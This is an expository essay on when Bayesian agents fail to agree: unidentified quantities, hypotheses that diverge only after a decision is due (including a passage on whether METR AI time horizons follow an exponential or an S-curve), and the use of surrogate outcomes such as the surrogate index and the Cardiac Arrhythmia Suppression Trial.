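
Bob's reaction in the example also looks excessive, since he dismisses the signals entirely over a two-point difference from the share he expected. He does so because his band has sharp edges. When the densities are smooth, the outcome depends on their tails, meaning how fast each person's density falls as the share moves away from the expected one. Suppose Alice expects 60% in state A and 40% in state B, Bob expects 70% and 30%, and both start at even odds. The share turns out to be 60%, which is 10 points from Bob's expectation for A and 30 points from his expectation for B.

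If Bob's doubt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, a share of 60% favours A by about nine million to one, and the ratio grows without limit as the standard deviation shrinks, so Bob and Alice agree. But if the density of his distribution far from the expected share falls only as the inverse square of the distance, a miss three times as large is only nine times less likely, however small his overall doubt. Bob's confidence in A then stops at 90%, while Alice becomes practically certain.

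People therefore come to agree in the limit if the tails are thin, as in the normal and exponential distributions, but not if they are thick, as in the Pareto and t-distributions. Thick tails arise naturally when people are unsure how good their models are. For example, a normal distribution becomes a t-distribution when its spread is unknown. However, thick tails by themselves don't produce a large disagreement unless people expect noticeably different things. The lasting gap in this smooth example is ten percentage points rather than a third, and it would be less than a tenth of a point if Alice expected 69% instead of 60%.

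### Agreement that does not last

Disagreement can also disappear for a long time and then return. The next table uses the example with narrow bands again, with *a* signals making up exactly 70% of the record at every stage.

| Signals | Alice: state A | Bob: state A | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 33 |
| 10 | 93.1% | 98.7% | 6 |
| 100 | 99.77% | 99.94% | 0.2 |
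| 1,000 | 99.93% | 99.95% | less than 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | 92% | 8 |
| 20,000 | 99.98% | 67% | 33 |

With 1,000 signals, Bob cannot yet distinguish a share of 70% from the 72% he expected, and either one is good evidence for A. With 20,000 he can, and he concludes that the signals are worthless. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if people would agree when certain how the signals work, then people with a small enough doubt about this will agree as closely and for as long as one likes before they diverge. But the agreement can also be brief. In one of their calculations, expected disagreement began to grow rapidly after about 30 signals, even though people knew the probabilities to about three decimal places.

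### Don't people know which way a signal points?

A reader may object that Alice and Bob are being unreasonable, because residue is evidence of a nuclear programme and finding more of it should never make anyone less confident that there is one.

Acemoglu and colleagues reply with the example of a university president deciding whether to approve a promotion. The department head tells her that one journal publishes only exceptional work. The candidate has three papers in it, and two more would make the president more inclined to approve. But if the candidate had 2,000, the president would begin to doubt the claim about the journal. Similarly, residue at three sites might look like conclusive evidence, but residue everywhere in the country would suggest that the instruments are faulty or responding to something in the local geography.

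These examples show that sensible people don't hold on to an interpretation of the evidence whatever happens. They are less convincing about ordinary records, because they involve frequencies that nobody expected, and the limiting opinion depends on the densities at the share that actually occurs. The objection is also right when everyone is certain that a's will be the majority in state A and the minority in state B. Acemoglu and colleagues show in their earlier paper that everyone then learns the truth and agrees, even if nobody knows the exact shares. To meet this condition in the inspection example, Alice and Bob would have to rule out misleading signals entirely instead of giving them a one-in-ten chance.

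A weaker assumption is that a larger share of *a* signals never counts as evidence against state A. This doesn't guarantee agreement, because a person may still consider a wide range of shares uninformative. For some kinds of doubt, even when the doubt is vanishingly small, each person still assigns a fixed positive probability to lasting disagreement, though it is no longer close to 1.

### What evidence can change about an unidentified quantity

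Alice and Bob's trouble with the inspections is an instance of a general fact about Bayesian updating. Suppose a friend rolls a red die and a blue die out of sight and tells you only that they total 4. The identified set is the three rolls consistent with that total, which are, with red first, 1 and 3, 2 and 2, and 3 and 1.

Bob thinks both dice are fair, so he gives each of the three rolls a probability of 1/3. Alice thinks the blue die is fair but that the red one lands on 1 half the time and on each other number a tenth of the time. Before the announcement, she thought the first roll was five times as probable as either of the others. She still does, so she gives the three rolls probabilities of 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7. Both of them learned something about the red die from the announcement, for example that it didn't land on 6, but neither changed the relative odds they give to the remaining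 rolls.

To state this generally, write φ for what the data identify (the total) and λ for what they do not (the red die). Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, give a definition due to the statistician Philip Dawid, by which λ is unidentifiable if

P(λ | φ, data) = P(λ | φ).

This holds exactly when the likelihood depends on φ alone. A person's overall opinion about λ is then the average of P(λ | φ) over her posterior for φ. The data can change that opinion only by changing her opinion about φ, and only if her prior treats λ and φ as dependent. If Alice thought the dice were independent and the friend had announced the blue die's result instead, she would have learned nothing about the red one.

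In the inspection example, φ is the long-run share of sites with residue and λ is whether the programme exists. The formula for the limiting posterior is P(λ | φ) written in terms of the densities f_A and f_B, which link φ to λ.

A Bayesian can therefore analyse an unidentified model without special difficulty, as long as she has a proper prior, one whose probabilities add up to 1. But there is "no Bayesian free lunch", as Poirier (1998) puts it in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, because for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, describe exceptions in which adding a prior makes an unidentified parameter identified in the Bayesian sense, although the likelihood is unchanged.

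### Missing test results

A study of HIV infection shows how easily people can mistake the effect of a prior for evidence. Researchers drew blood from 787 people, of whom 699 tested negative, 52 tested positive, and 36 had missing results. Depending on how many of those 36 people were infected, the infection rate in the sample was between 6.6% and 11.2%. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, compares two ways of handling the missing results. If they are missing at random, the best estimate is about 7%. If infection may affect whether a result is missing, and every possible infection rate among the 36 people is equally likely, the estimate is about 9%. The study can't show which assumption is right, because nobody knows the missing results.

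Yet when Gustafson gives the two assumptions equal prior probabilities and updates on the data, the probability that the results are missing at random rises to 79%. This happens because the assumptions come with different priors for the fraction of results missing, which the data do reveal. Under missing at random, every fraction is equally likely beforehand, while under the other assumption very small fractions are improbable. The actual fraction, 4.6%, therefore favours missing at random by 3.7 to 1. If half the results had been missing, the same calculation would have favoured the other assumption by about 1.5 to 1.

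Neither figure has anything to do with whether infected people were more likely to have missing results. If the two priors had agreed about everything identifiable, the odds would have stayed even. Gustafson's formula for these odds in large samples, like the one for Alice and Bob, multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of two prior densities at the value the data reveal.

The prior also affects how precise an estimate looks. Suppose a much larger study found the same proportions, and its analyst again thought every infected fraction of the missing group equally likely. The middle 90% of her posterior would run from about 6.8% to 11.0%, excluding values at each end that fit the data equally well. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, prove that this generally happens in large samples, and recommend that analysts also report the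 identified set and the prior over the values in it.

Macroeconomists face this problem when they estimate how an economy responds to a change in interest rates or oil supply. They often use a structural vector autoregression, a set of equations fitted to several economic series at once, with added assumptions to separate causes from effects. Weak assumptions leave a range of possible responses. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes that data cannot revise the prior within that range. *Projection Inference for set-identified SVARs* (2025) points out that the prior therefore still influences the results even with an infinite sample.

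A vague prior does not solve this. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) considers a decision maker who allows several distributions within each identified set instead of choosing one. She can learn from more data which identified set she is in, but the data give her no reason to drop any distribution within it. Her credal set therefore need not shrink to one distribution, unlike the credal sets in Schervish and Seidenfeld's theorem about predictions.

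In practice, this matters more when the identified set is wide. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* reports that in some applications much of the apparent information in the posterior has turned out to come from the prior. In the paper's oil market model, however, the data and assumptions restricted the responses to a supply shock so tightly that the choice of prior had little effect on them.

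## What if the hypotheses part only after the decision has to be made?

Two people who share all their evidence can still disagree about what the world will be like in three hundred years, even though the Blackwell–Dubins theorem covers every future event. The theorem guarantees agreement only in the limit, and the evidence that brings people together may arrive long after one of them has had to act.

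### The sealed deed

Suppose that a trust owns a lake. In year 100 its trustees will open a sealed deed, which orders them either to restore the lake or to drain it. Until then they publish accounts every year, and nothing in the accounts depends on the deed. Alice thinks it 80% likely that the deed orders restoration, and Bob thinks it 20% likely. They make identical forecasts about the next set of accounts, and about the next fifty. But the total variation distance between their forecasts for the years after the opening is

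|0.8 − 0.2| = 0.6,

and it stays at 0.6 through year 99. When the trustees open the deed, it drops to zero.

This satisfies the theorem, and so would a deed that the trustees could not open until year 10,000. For any amount of shared evidence, there are hypotheses that it does nothing to separate. So if a donor must decide in year 50 whether to support the trust, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the evidence will have settled anything by then.

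The disagreement is smaller if the hypotheses' forecasts are closer together. Suppose one person gives a hypothesis probability a, another gives it probability b, and both give the remaining probability to its only rival. If the hypotheses' forecasts for the later period are a distance τ apart, the two people's forecasts are |a − b| × τ apart. Here τ is 1, because the trustees cannot both restore the lake and drain it. If one version of the deed made restoration 70% likely and the other 30%, τ would be 0.4 and the two people's forecasts would be 0.24 apart.

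When people merge slowly over a coin, they can see some progress. In the coins that QuantEcon simulated, the average distance had fallen to 0.49 after 500 tosses. Alice and Bob see no such decline, and 99 years of identical, accurate forecasts could easily persuade an onlooker that they agree about the trust. For a decision due in year n, a more useful measure is the distance between their original forecasts of the records that will exist by then. That distance never shrinks as n increases. For the trust, it is 0 up to year 99 and 0.6 from year 100, so the donor knows in advance that waiting until year 50 will not help.

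Economists often have a good reason not to worry about this. Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2014), in *Learning the Ergodic Decomposition*, consider stationary processes, whose statistics do not depend on the date. They prove that a Bayesian's forecasts of the near future become, in most periods, nearly as good as if she had known the long-run frequencies from the start. Nothing can ensure that she learns to predict long-run events correctly, but they note that economic models discount later periods, so only the near future matters. Discounting doesn't help someone who cares as much about the year 2300 as about next year. Their theorem also doesn't cover the trust, because its behaviour changes on a fixed date.

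Even in a stationary world, a good forecasting record can hide ignorance. In one of Al-Najjar and Shmaya's examples, war breaks out in half of all years. In a peaceful year, the economy is good or bad depending only on how long the peace has lasted, by a rule that nobody knows beforehand. An observer learns the rule piece by piece, but she can only guess how the economy will do the first time peace reaches a new length. These occasions become rarer but never stop. She will wait about 2,000 years on average for the first tenth consecutive year of peace, and about two million for the first twentieth.

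### Exponential or logistic?

Real hypotheses seldom agree perfectly and then split on a known date. More often they drift apart, slowly at first. Suppose an epidemic starts with one case and the total doubles every week. On one hypothesis it will keep doubling. On the other it follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts out like an exponential and then levels off, here at a ceiling of 1,000 because only 1,000 people can catch the disease. If both curves have the same underlying growth rate, then when the exponential reaches x, the logistic has reached

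1000x / (x + 999).

| Weeks | Exponential | Logistic | Logistic is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 3.3 | 10 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 5.6 | 50 | 47.7 | 5% |
| 6.6 | 100 | 91 | 9% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 13.3 | 10,000 | 909 | 91% |

A hospital that has to order beds in week 6 would expect 64 cases by then under one hypothesis and 60 under the other. By week 13, it would expect 8,192 and 891.

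How long the difference stays hidden depends on measurement error. Suppose a count is typically off by 10%, and we want the curves to be two standard errors apart, enough for a count to typically favour the true one by about 7 to 1. With a single count, this takes until the exponential reaches about 220, almost eight weeks in. Even then, if the exponential is true and Alice began with 80% confidence in it and Bob with 20%, they would typically be at 97% and 65%.

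More observations shorten the wait. A hundred independent counts in the same week reduce the error to 1%, and the curves then separate at about 21 cases, after four and a half weeks. The hospital can therefore tell them apart a little over three weeks sooner with a hundred times as much data. A ceiling a thousand times higher would delay this by ten weeks, because the early gap between the curves is roughly the current number of cases divided by the ceiling. Averaging also does not remove an error that all the counts share. If clinics miss more cases as they fill up, for example, an exponential epidemic will look like a logistic one.

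These figures assume that the hospital knows the starting point and the growth rate. If it has to estimate them from the same counts, an exponential curve with a slightly slower growth rate can look much like the logistic one. With 10% errors and counts spread evenly over the time cases take to grow from 1 to 100, the hospital would need about 40 counts to tell the curves apart if it knew the starting point and rate, and about 300 if it had to estimate them.

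Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why this problem is so common. They write the growth of a quantity y as

y′ = k × H(y) × y,

where k is the initial growth rate and H is a brake that falls from 1 to 0 as y approaches its ceiling L. Early data reveal a lot about k and little about H. In the logistic curve the brake, H = 1 − y/L, starts to act at once, so three perfectly accurate measurements determine the whole curve. But suppose the brake has no effect until y reaches half its ceiling. A process with a ceiling of 1,000 and another with a ceiling of a million then produce identical data up to 500, and even infinitely many perfect measurements below that level cannot distinguish them. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated two epidemics that differed in people's immunity and in how long they took to become infectious. The case counts matched for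 18 days and then diverged sharply.

Someone who fits a logistic curve to such data will still get an estimate of the ceiling, because she has assumed the shape of the brake. Sandberg and colleagues found that early fits tend to put the bend close to the present. They recommend treating an estimated ceiling as a lower bound when the brake grows at least steadily with y. Peak oil forecasts had a similar history. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and others kept predicting an imminent peak while production rose.

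### Grue

Goodman's riddle about the emeralds is the extreme case. He called a thing "grue" if it is green when examined before a date T, and blue otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* points out that one can define infinitely many predicates like this. Becker (1977), in *The General Form Of The New Riddle Of Induction*, argues more generally that any data can "confirm" any prediction unless the definition of confirmation includes some test of which generalisations are lawlike. One can attach any continuation to the record so far, and each resulting hypothesis gives that record a probability of 1, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1.

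The main reply is that the continuations are not equally credible to begin with. A law that holds at all times is simpler than one that changes on a date. Nobody knows of a mechanism that would turn newly found emeralds blue, and many dates have already passed without such a change.

Suppose Alice gives 50% to emeralds always being green and spreads the other 50% over the years in which the colour might change, with a probability of 1/(2k(k + 1)) for year k. (She could not give every year the same probability, because infinitely many equal shares cannot add up to 50%.) After 99 years of green emeralds, a change in any of those years has been ruled out, and the later years began with a combined probability of only 0.5%. Her probability that emeralds are always green therefore rises to 99%. The record is strong evidence against a change of colour in general, although it does not affect the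 odds between permanent green and a change in year 200.

This reply needs a standard of simplicity, and we can't get one from grammar. If "bleen" means the reverse of grue, someone who grew up with those words would define a green thing as one that is grue if examined before T and bleen otherwise, so to her "green" is the word that mentions a date. The philosopher Richard Swinburne answered that people can tell whether a stone is green without knowing the date, but can't tell whether it is grue. Goodman's own answer was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. Entrenchment describes how people choose their predictions more than it justifies the choice, and it offers little guidance about a process too new to have a history.

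### When every rival has a mechanism

Simplicity and mechanism can also support different hypotheses. An exponential has one fewer parameter than a logistic curve, but an epidemic cannot grow exponentially forever because it runs out of people to infect. Sandberg and colleagues regard such knowledge of the process as the main remedy for bad forecasts. Their numerical demonstration is less convincing. They repeatedly estimated a ceiling from five noisy early points. The true value was 1, and the average estimate improved from 0.88 to 1.04 when they supplied the correct growth rate. However, their prior for the ceiling was uniform between 0 and 2, so its mean already equalled the true value, and supplying the growth rate raised the standard deviation of the estimates from 0.14 to 0.19.

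A mechanism also weakens the argument against grue-like hypotheses. Suppose Alice has a specific reason to expect emeralds to change colour in year 200. She gives that date 10%, spreads only 40% over all dates as before, and leaves 50% for permanent green. After 99 green years, the probability of a change in year 200 has risen to 17%, and permanent green is still five times as likely. The argument from past regularities relied on spreading the probability of a change thinly over many dates, and she no longer has a reason to do that.

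In a current dispute about progress in AI, both sides have a mechanism to support their view. The research non-profit METR measures an AI system by its time horizon, the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take human professionals. These horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 leading systems and found that its steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. They concede that data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or an S-curve, so they also argue from a mechanism. They say that gains from larger models levelled off, and that training models to reason step by step then produced a second surge, which should level off too. They prove that a product of such S-curves grows exponentially at first and flattens after the last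 one. Someone who expects the exponential to continue can accept all of this and add that researchers will keep finding new S-curves.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts that the next model released was well above the fitted curve. That is good evidence against a plateau beginning in 2025, but hardly any against the same mechanism with a bend in 2030, because we would then have expected almost the same result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects the logistic fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing, but a logistic curve with a distant bend would show no sign of slowing yet either.

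Measurement error makes a later bend hard to see. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With errors that large, a single measurement would not distinguish the two epidemic curves until the exponential had passed 2,400, well after the logistic had begun to flatten. By May 2026, METR was also warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

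Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not challenge the exponential growth, but a bend in the curve could come from the choice of the time-horizon scale, even if the underlying ability improved steadily.

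For people who don't understand the process behind a trend, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, which gives the trend an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has. If AI's rapid improvement began in 2019, the chance that it ends within two more years is 2/9, or 22%; if it began in 2017, the chance is 18%. Alice's original way of spreading her doubts about emeralds follows almost the same rule. People who know something about the process can do better. For example, the airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, a limit that a good engineer could have worked out from the design of the ramjet.

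If two conflicting hypotheses both fit the record and neither uses better entrenched terms, Goodman counts neither as projectible, meaning fit to base predictions on. Someone who has to act before the hypotheses' predictions diverge must still give each one a probability, which will depend mostly on how plausible she finds its mechanism.

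## Can short-run results stand in for long-run effects?

Someone who has to act before the predictions of two hypotheses diverge may still have records of earlier cases whose later outcomes are known. A cancer doctor cannot wait ten years to see whether a new drug prolongs life, but she can see within months whether it shrinks tumours, and she knows from earlier patients how tumour size relates to survival. Tumour size is then a surrogate outcome, an early result that researchers use in place of a later one. Surrogates can predict long-run effects well, but those predictions depend on an assumption that the short-run data cannot test. If the assumption is false, a harmful treatment can look beneficial.

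### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine many early outcomes into one forecast of the late outcome. They need two sets of data. The first is an experiment that records who received a treatment and how everyone fared soon afterwards. The second is a sample of past cases that records early and late outcomes, but not who was treated. An analyst then takes three steps:

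1. She uses the past sample to estimate how the early outcomes predict the late one.
2. She applies that relation to each person in the experiment. The predicted late outcome is the person's surrogate index.
3. She compares the average index of the treated and untreated groups.

Suppose that smaller classes raise maths scores by 3 points and reading scores by 2 points. Among past pupils, each extra maths point was associated with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of finishing school, and each extra reading point with a 1 percentage point higher chance. The estimated effect of smaller classes on finishing school is then 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 3.5 percentage points.

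To state the assumptions, let W be the treatment (1 or 0), S the early outcomes, Y the late outcome, and X a person's characteristics before treatment. P is the person's sample, either E (the experiment) or O (the past cases). Y(1) and Y(0) are the person's late outcomes with and without treatment, and S(1) and S(0) are the corresponding early outcomes. ⊥ means "is independent of", and | means "given".

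Unconfounded treatment: W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X, P = E

Surrogacy: W ⊥ Y | S, X, P = E

Comparability: P ⊥ Y | S, X

Treatment is unconfounded if, among people with the same characteristics, those who receive it would otherwise have fared no differently from those who don't. Random assignment ensures this. Surrogacy, which the statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989, means that once we know a person's early outcomes and characteristics, knowing whether she was treated does not help predict her late outcome. Comparability means that people with the same early outcomes and characteristics have the same distribution of late outcomes in both samples. The method also needs treated and untreated people with similar characteristics and early outcomes, and past cases that resemble them.

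The last two assumptions let the analyst fill in the missing late outcomes. For a treated person,

E[Y | S, X, W = 1, P = E] = E[Y | S, X, P = E] = E[Y | S, X, P = O].

The first equality follows from surrogacy, and the second follows from comparability. The analyst can estimate the last expression from the past sample. The same argument works for an untreated person.

Surrogacy combines two conditions, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out. The treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early ones, and no hidden factor may influence both the early and late outcomes. Measuring more early outcomes makes the first condition easier to believe. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of *The Surrogate Index*, give the example of a firm that judges advertisements by clicks. If its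 past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were probably more likely to buy. A clickbait advertisement would attract clicks without making anyone want the product, so it would be better for the firm to also measure how long visitors stay on its website.

But Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions together have no testable implications. The experiment contains no late outcomes and the past sample contains no treatments, so neither shows what happened to treated people in the long run. Given only these two samples, the hypothesis that surrogacy holds is observationally equivalent to many hypotheses in which it fails.

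### Job training in Riverside

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a programme whose long-run results they already knew. In the late 1980s, a randomised trial in Riverside, California, offered 4,405 welfare recipients help finding work through a programme called GAIN, while 1,040 others served as a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2) and average quarterly earnings by $249.

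The researchers set aside Riverside's late outcomes and tried to recover these effects from early employment, earnings and welfare receipt. For the past sample, they used 13,725 people from trials in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been treated there. The next table compares the surrogate index with the simpler method of assuming that the average effect so far will continue.

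| Quarters of early data | Average effect on employment so far | Estimate from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true nine-year effect on employment. Its earnings estimate of $239 was also close, while the average effect over those six quarters was $327. Extending that average to nine years gave too high a figure because the programme's benefits were large at first and then faded. The index's standard error on employment was 0.6 points, half that of the direct nine-year estimate, because the index leaves out variation in late employment that the early outcomes do not predict.

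An analyst in 1990 could not have known from her data that six quarters were enough. With one quarter, she would have estimated about a sixth of the true effect. Athey and colleagues had the late outcomes, so they could check whether surrogacy and comparability held. With one quarter of early data, surrogacy failed, because treatment still predicted a 5.2-point difference in employment among people with the same early outcomes. With six quarters, the difference was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Comparability failed with anything from five to 24 quarters of data, because people in Riverside had significantly different late employment from people elsewhere with the same early outcomes and characteristics. The six-quarter estimate was still good, which suggests that small violations need not bias the estimate much, but it is weaker evidence that the next application will turn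 out as well.

### How a benefit can turn into a harm

A hypothetical school programme drills pupils for a test and raises their scores by 1 point. Each point has been associated with $2,000 more in yearly earnings at age 30, so the index gives an effect of +$2,000. But the drilling also replaces practical training that no test measures, which lowers those earnings by $3,000. The true effect is $2,000 − $3,000 = −$1,000.

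| Direct effect that bypasses the score | Score gain in the trial | Past earnings per point | Estimate from the index | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| −1 | 1 | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| −2 | 1 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| −3 | 1 | +2 | +2 | −1 |

All four hypotheses give the same probabilities to the trial's scores and to the past records, so even a trial with a million pupils could not tell them apart. The sign is wrong whenever the direct effect is negative and larger than the benefit that comes through the score. (If no past pupil took the programme, the direct effect violates comparability as well as surrogacy, because pupils in the trial then earn less on average than past pupils with the same scores.)

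The sign can also reverse when the treatment has no direct effect on the late outcome. Diligent pupils might both score higher and earn more, even if a higher score by itself does nothing for earnings, or lowers them by steering pupils into the wrong careers. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the early outcome and a better early outcome is associated with a better late one, but the treatment makes the late outcome worse.

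### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have had a heart attack often develop extra, irregular heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress these beats, expecting this to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing irregular heartbeats after a heart attack prevented deaths. The researchers first gave a drug to heart attack survivors who had frequent irregular beats. If the drug suppressed those beats, they then randomly assigned the patient to an active drug or a placebo. In 1989 they stopped using two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because more patients had died on them than on placebo. Debra Echt and colleagues reported the deaths, over an average follow-up of ten months, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991.

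| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo, and the largest excess was in deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. Anyone predicting from the relation between irregular beats and death in earlier patients would have expected the opposite. The drugs may have triggered fatal rhythms, a direct effect like that of the drilling. Or the irregular beats may have been mainly a sign of heart damage, which suppressing them would not have repaired. Surrogacy fails under either explanation. The doctors learned of their mistake because somebody ran a trial that counted deaths and the late outcome arrived within months.

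### Nine long-run trials

The Riverside programme and the heart drugs are single cases, one a success and the other a disaster. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested the surrogate index more broadly, on nine randomised trials in development economics. These included cash grants in Uganda, psychotherapy in Pakistan and deworming in Kenya, with follow-ups of 5 to 20 years.

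For each trial, they first estimated the actual long-run effect. They then pretended not to have the late outcomes, trained an index on the control group, and used it to estimate the same effect from early outcomes alone. They repeated this with ten versions of the method and 743 combinations of treatment, early outcomes and late outcome.

All ten versions underestimated the effects on average, by between 0.05 and 0.07 standard deviations of the late outcome. The average true effect was 0.105, so estimates from the index were typically little more than half the true effect. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating a surrogate estimate as a reasonable lower bound, but any single estimate seems too unreliable for that. In the version they studied most closely, the bias averaged −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.09, so if the biases were normally distributed, about 29% of the estimates would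 be too high. The index also tended to pull estimates towards zero, which would make a harmful programme look less harmful.

The underestimates most likely arose because the surveys missed some of the ways the treatments worked. If deworming raises income through both education and social skills, and a survey records only education, the index will miss part of the benefit. Bernard and colleagues also give a less convincing explanation, which blames the prediction step because predicted outcomes varied much less than actual ones. The best forecast of a fair die roll is always 3.5, which is right on average even though it never varies. If surrogacy held, a correct index would likewise give the right average for each group, however little it varied between individuals.

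An index that predicted the late outcome well in the past sample was no less biased than one that predicted it badly. Predictive accuracy matters only to the extent that the treatment works through the same early outcomes that predict the late one. In the Colombian cash-transfer trial, for instance, family wealth before the transfer might predict university attendance very well, but the transfer cannot have changed it.

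Controlling for such background characteristics made the average underestimate larger for every prediction method, even though it should reduce bias. Bernard and colleagues think that leaving these characteristics out exaggerated the link between early and late outcomes, which partly offset the error from the missing surrogates, but they do not recommend relying on the two errors to cancel.

The bias should grow with time, because a longer gap leaves more room for effects that the early outcomes miss. The estimated absolute bias rose by about 0.009 standard deviations for each extra year between the last early measurement and the late outcome, or by 0.006 in comparisons restricted to the same treatment and outcome. But the standard error was 0.005 in both cases, so neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. If the larger one were right, ten more years would add 0.09 standard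 deviations, almost as much as the average treatment effect.

The test conditions also somewhat favored the method. Both samples came from the same trial, so comparability was less of a problem than usual. Researchers are also more likely to pay for a long follow-up when they expect early effects to last, so the late outcomes that get measured are easier to predict.

### What can we say without surrogacy?

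Several statisticians have tried to drop or weaken the assumption. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) allows a hidden factor to influence both early and late outcomes, provided that the data contain two indirect signs of it. Their example is Job Corps, an American youth training programme. Trainees earn less at first because they are investing time in class instead of working. In the past sample, however, low early earnings may also reflect low ability. An index that does not separate these two causes will treat the trainees' lost earnings as a sign of worse long-run outcomes.

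Hung and Chen use two indirect signs of ability, whether a person had a high-school equivalency certificate and whether English was her mother tongue. If these are related to each other and to later earnings in the right ways, researchers can use them to work out how much of the link between early and late earnings is due to ability. The trial itself found that Job Corps raised weekly earnings in the fourth year by $15.30. The ordinary index estimated the gain at $7.05, and the new method estimated it at $16.43.

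The new estimate is closer, but its standard error is $7.92, more than twice that of the ordinary index, so the data do not clearly show which estimate is better. The method also requires that a person's mother tongue affect her later earnings only through ability and the other measured variables, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Hung and Chen still have to assume that the treatment has no direct effect, because such an effect is "fundamentally unidentified" when no sample contains both the treatment and the late outcome. Their method therefore could not detect the harm done by the school drilling.

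A different approach allows for direct effects. It uses an experiment's early results to correct for hidden differences between treated and untreated people in the past data. However, *Long-Term Quantile Treatment Effects with Combined Experimental and Observational Data* (2026) explains that the past data must then record who received the treatment. Such records may exist for an old job-training scheme, but not for a treatment that nobody has tried before.

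An analyst who drops surrogacy without replacing it can still work out the identified set, the range of effects that fit the data. Suppose that half the people with some particular early outcomes received training, and that in comparable past cases half of such people were in work nine years later. Surrogacy implies that the trained and untrained people in this group do equally well. Without it, all the trained people might have jobs and none of the others, or the reverse, so the direct effect of training in this group could be anything from −100 to +100 percentage points. If 90% of the group will be in work, the range narrows to between −20 and +20 points, because at least 80% of each half must have jobs. When the late outcome has no upper or lower limit, any effect fits the data, however large.

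Using six quarters of early data from Riverside, Athey and colleagues calculated that the effect on employment could range from −18.6 to +12.4 points if they did not assume surrogacy. When they assumed surrogacy but not comparability, the range was −7.6 to +19.4 points. Both ranges include the true effect of 6.4 points, but neither shows whether the programme raised or lowered employment, so the sign of their precise estimate, 6.1 points, depended on the assumptions.

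The range narrows if the analyst assumes a limit on the size of the direct effect. In a randomised trial that satisfies comparability, a direct effect of at most c points can change the answer by at most c points in either direction. The Riverside estimate would therefore keep its sign, sampling error aside, as long as the direct effect was smaller than 6.1 points. People can then debate whether the direct effect could be that large, but they have to draw on knowledge of job training because the two samples can't supply the limit.

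Fan, Manzanares and colleagues (2026), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach*, develop this kind of check further. The experiment shows how likely people with given early outcomes are to have been treated, and the past sample shows how such people later fare. Neither shows how treatment and later outcomes are linked among these people. The paper describes that link with a copula, a function that specifies how two variables depend on each other separately from how each is distributed. Surrogacy amounts to assuming no link. If the analyst assumes some other link, the method gives the corresponding long-run effect, and if she leaves the link unspecified, it gives the identified set. The method still relies on comparability. They apply it to a programme against poverty in Pakistan and conclude that such checks matter in practice.

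### The missing past sample

All these methods require existing records of both early and late outcomes for the same people. Athey and colleagues would like researchers to build a public library of surrogate indices, each checked against several finished studies, so that evaluators of a new job-training scheme could use an index that had worked for earlier schemes. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) uses many past experiments to relax the assumptions behind the index. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, notes that even one long-run experiment can help check an index. Learning an index from experiments alone requires at least as many long-run experiments as the index has components.

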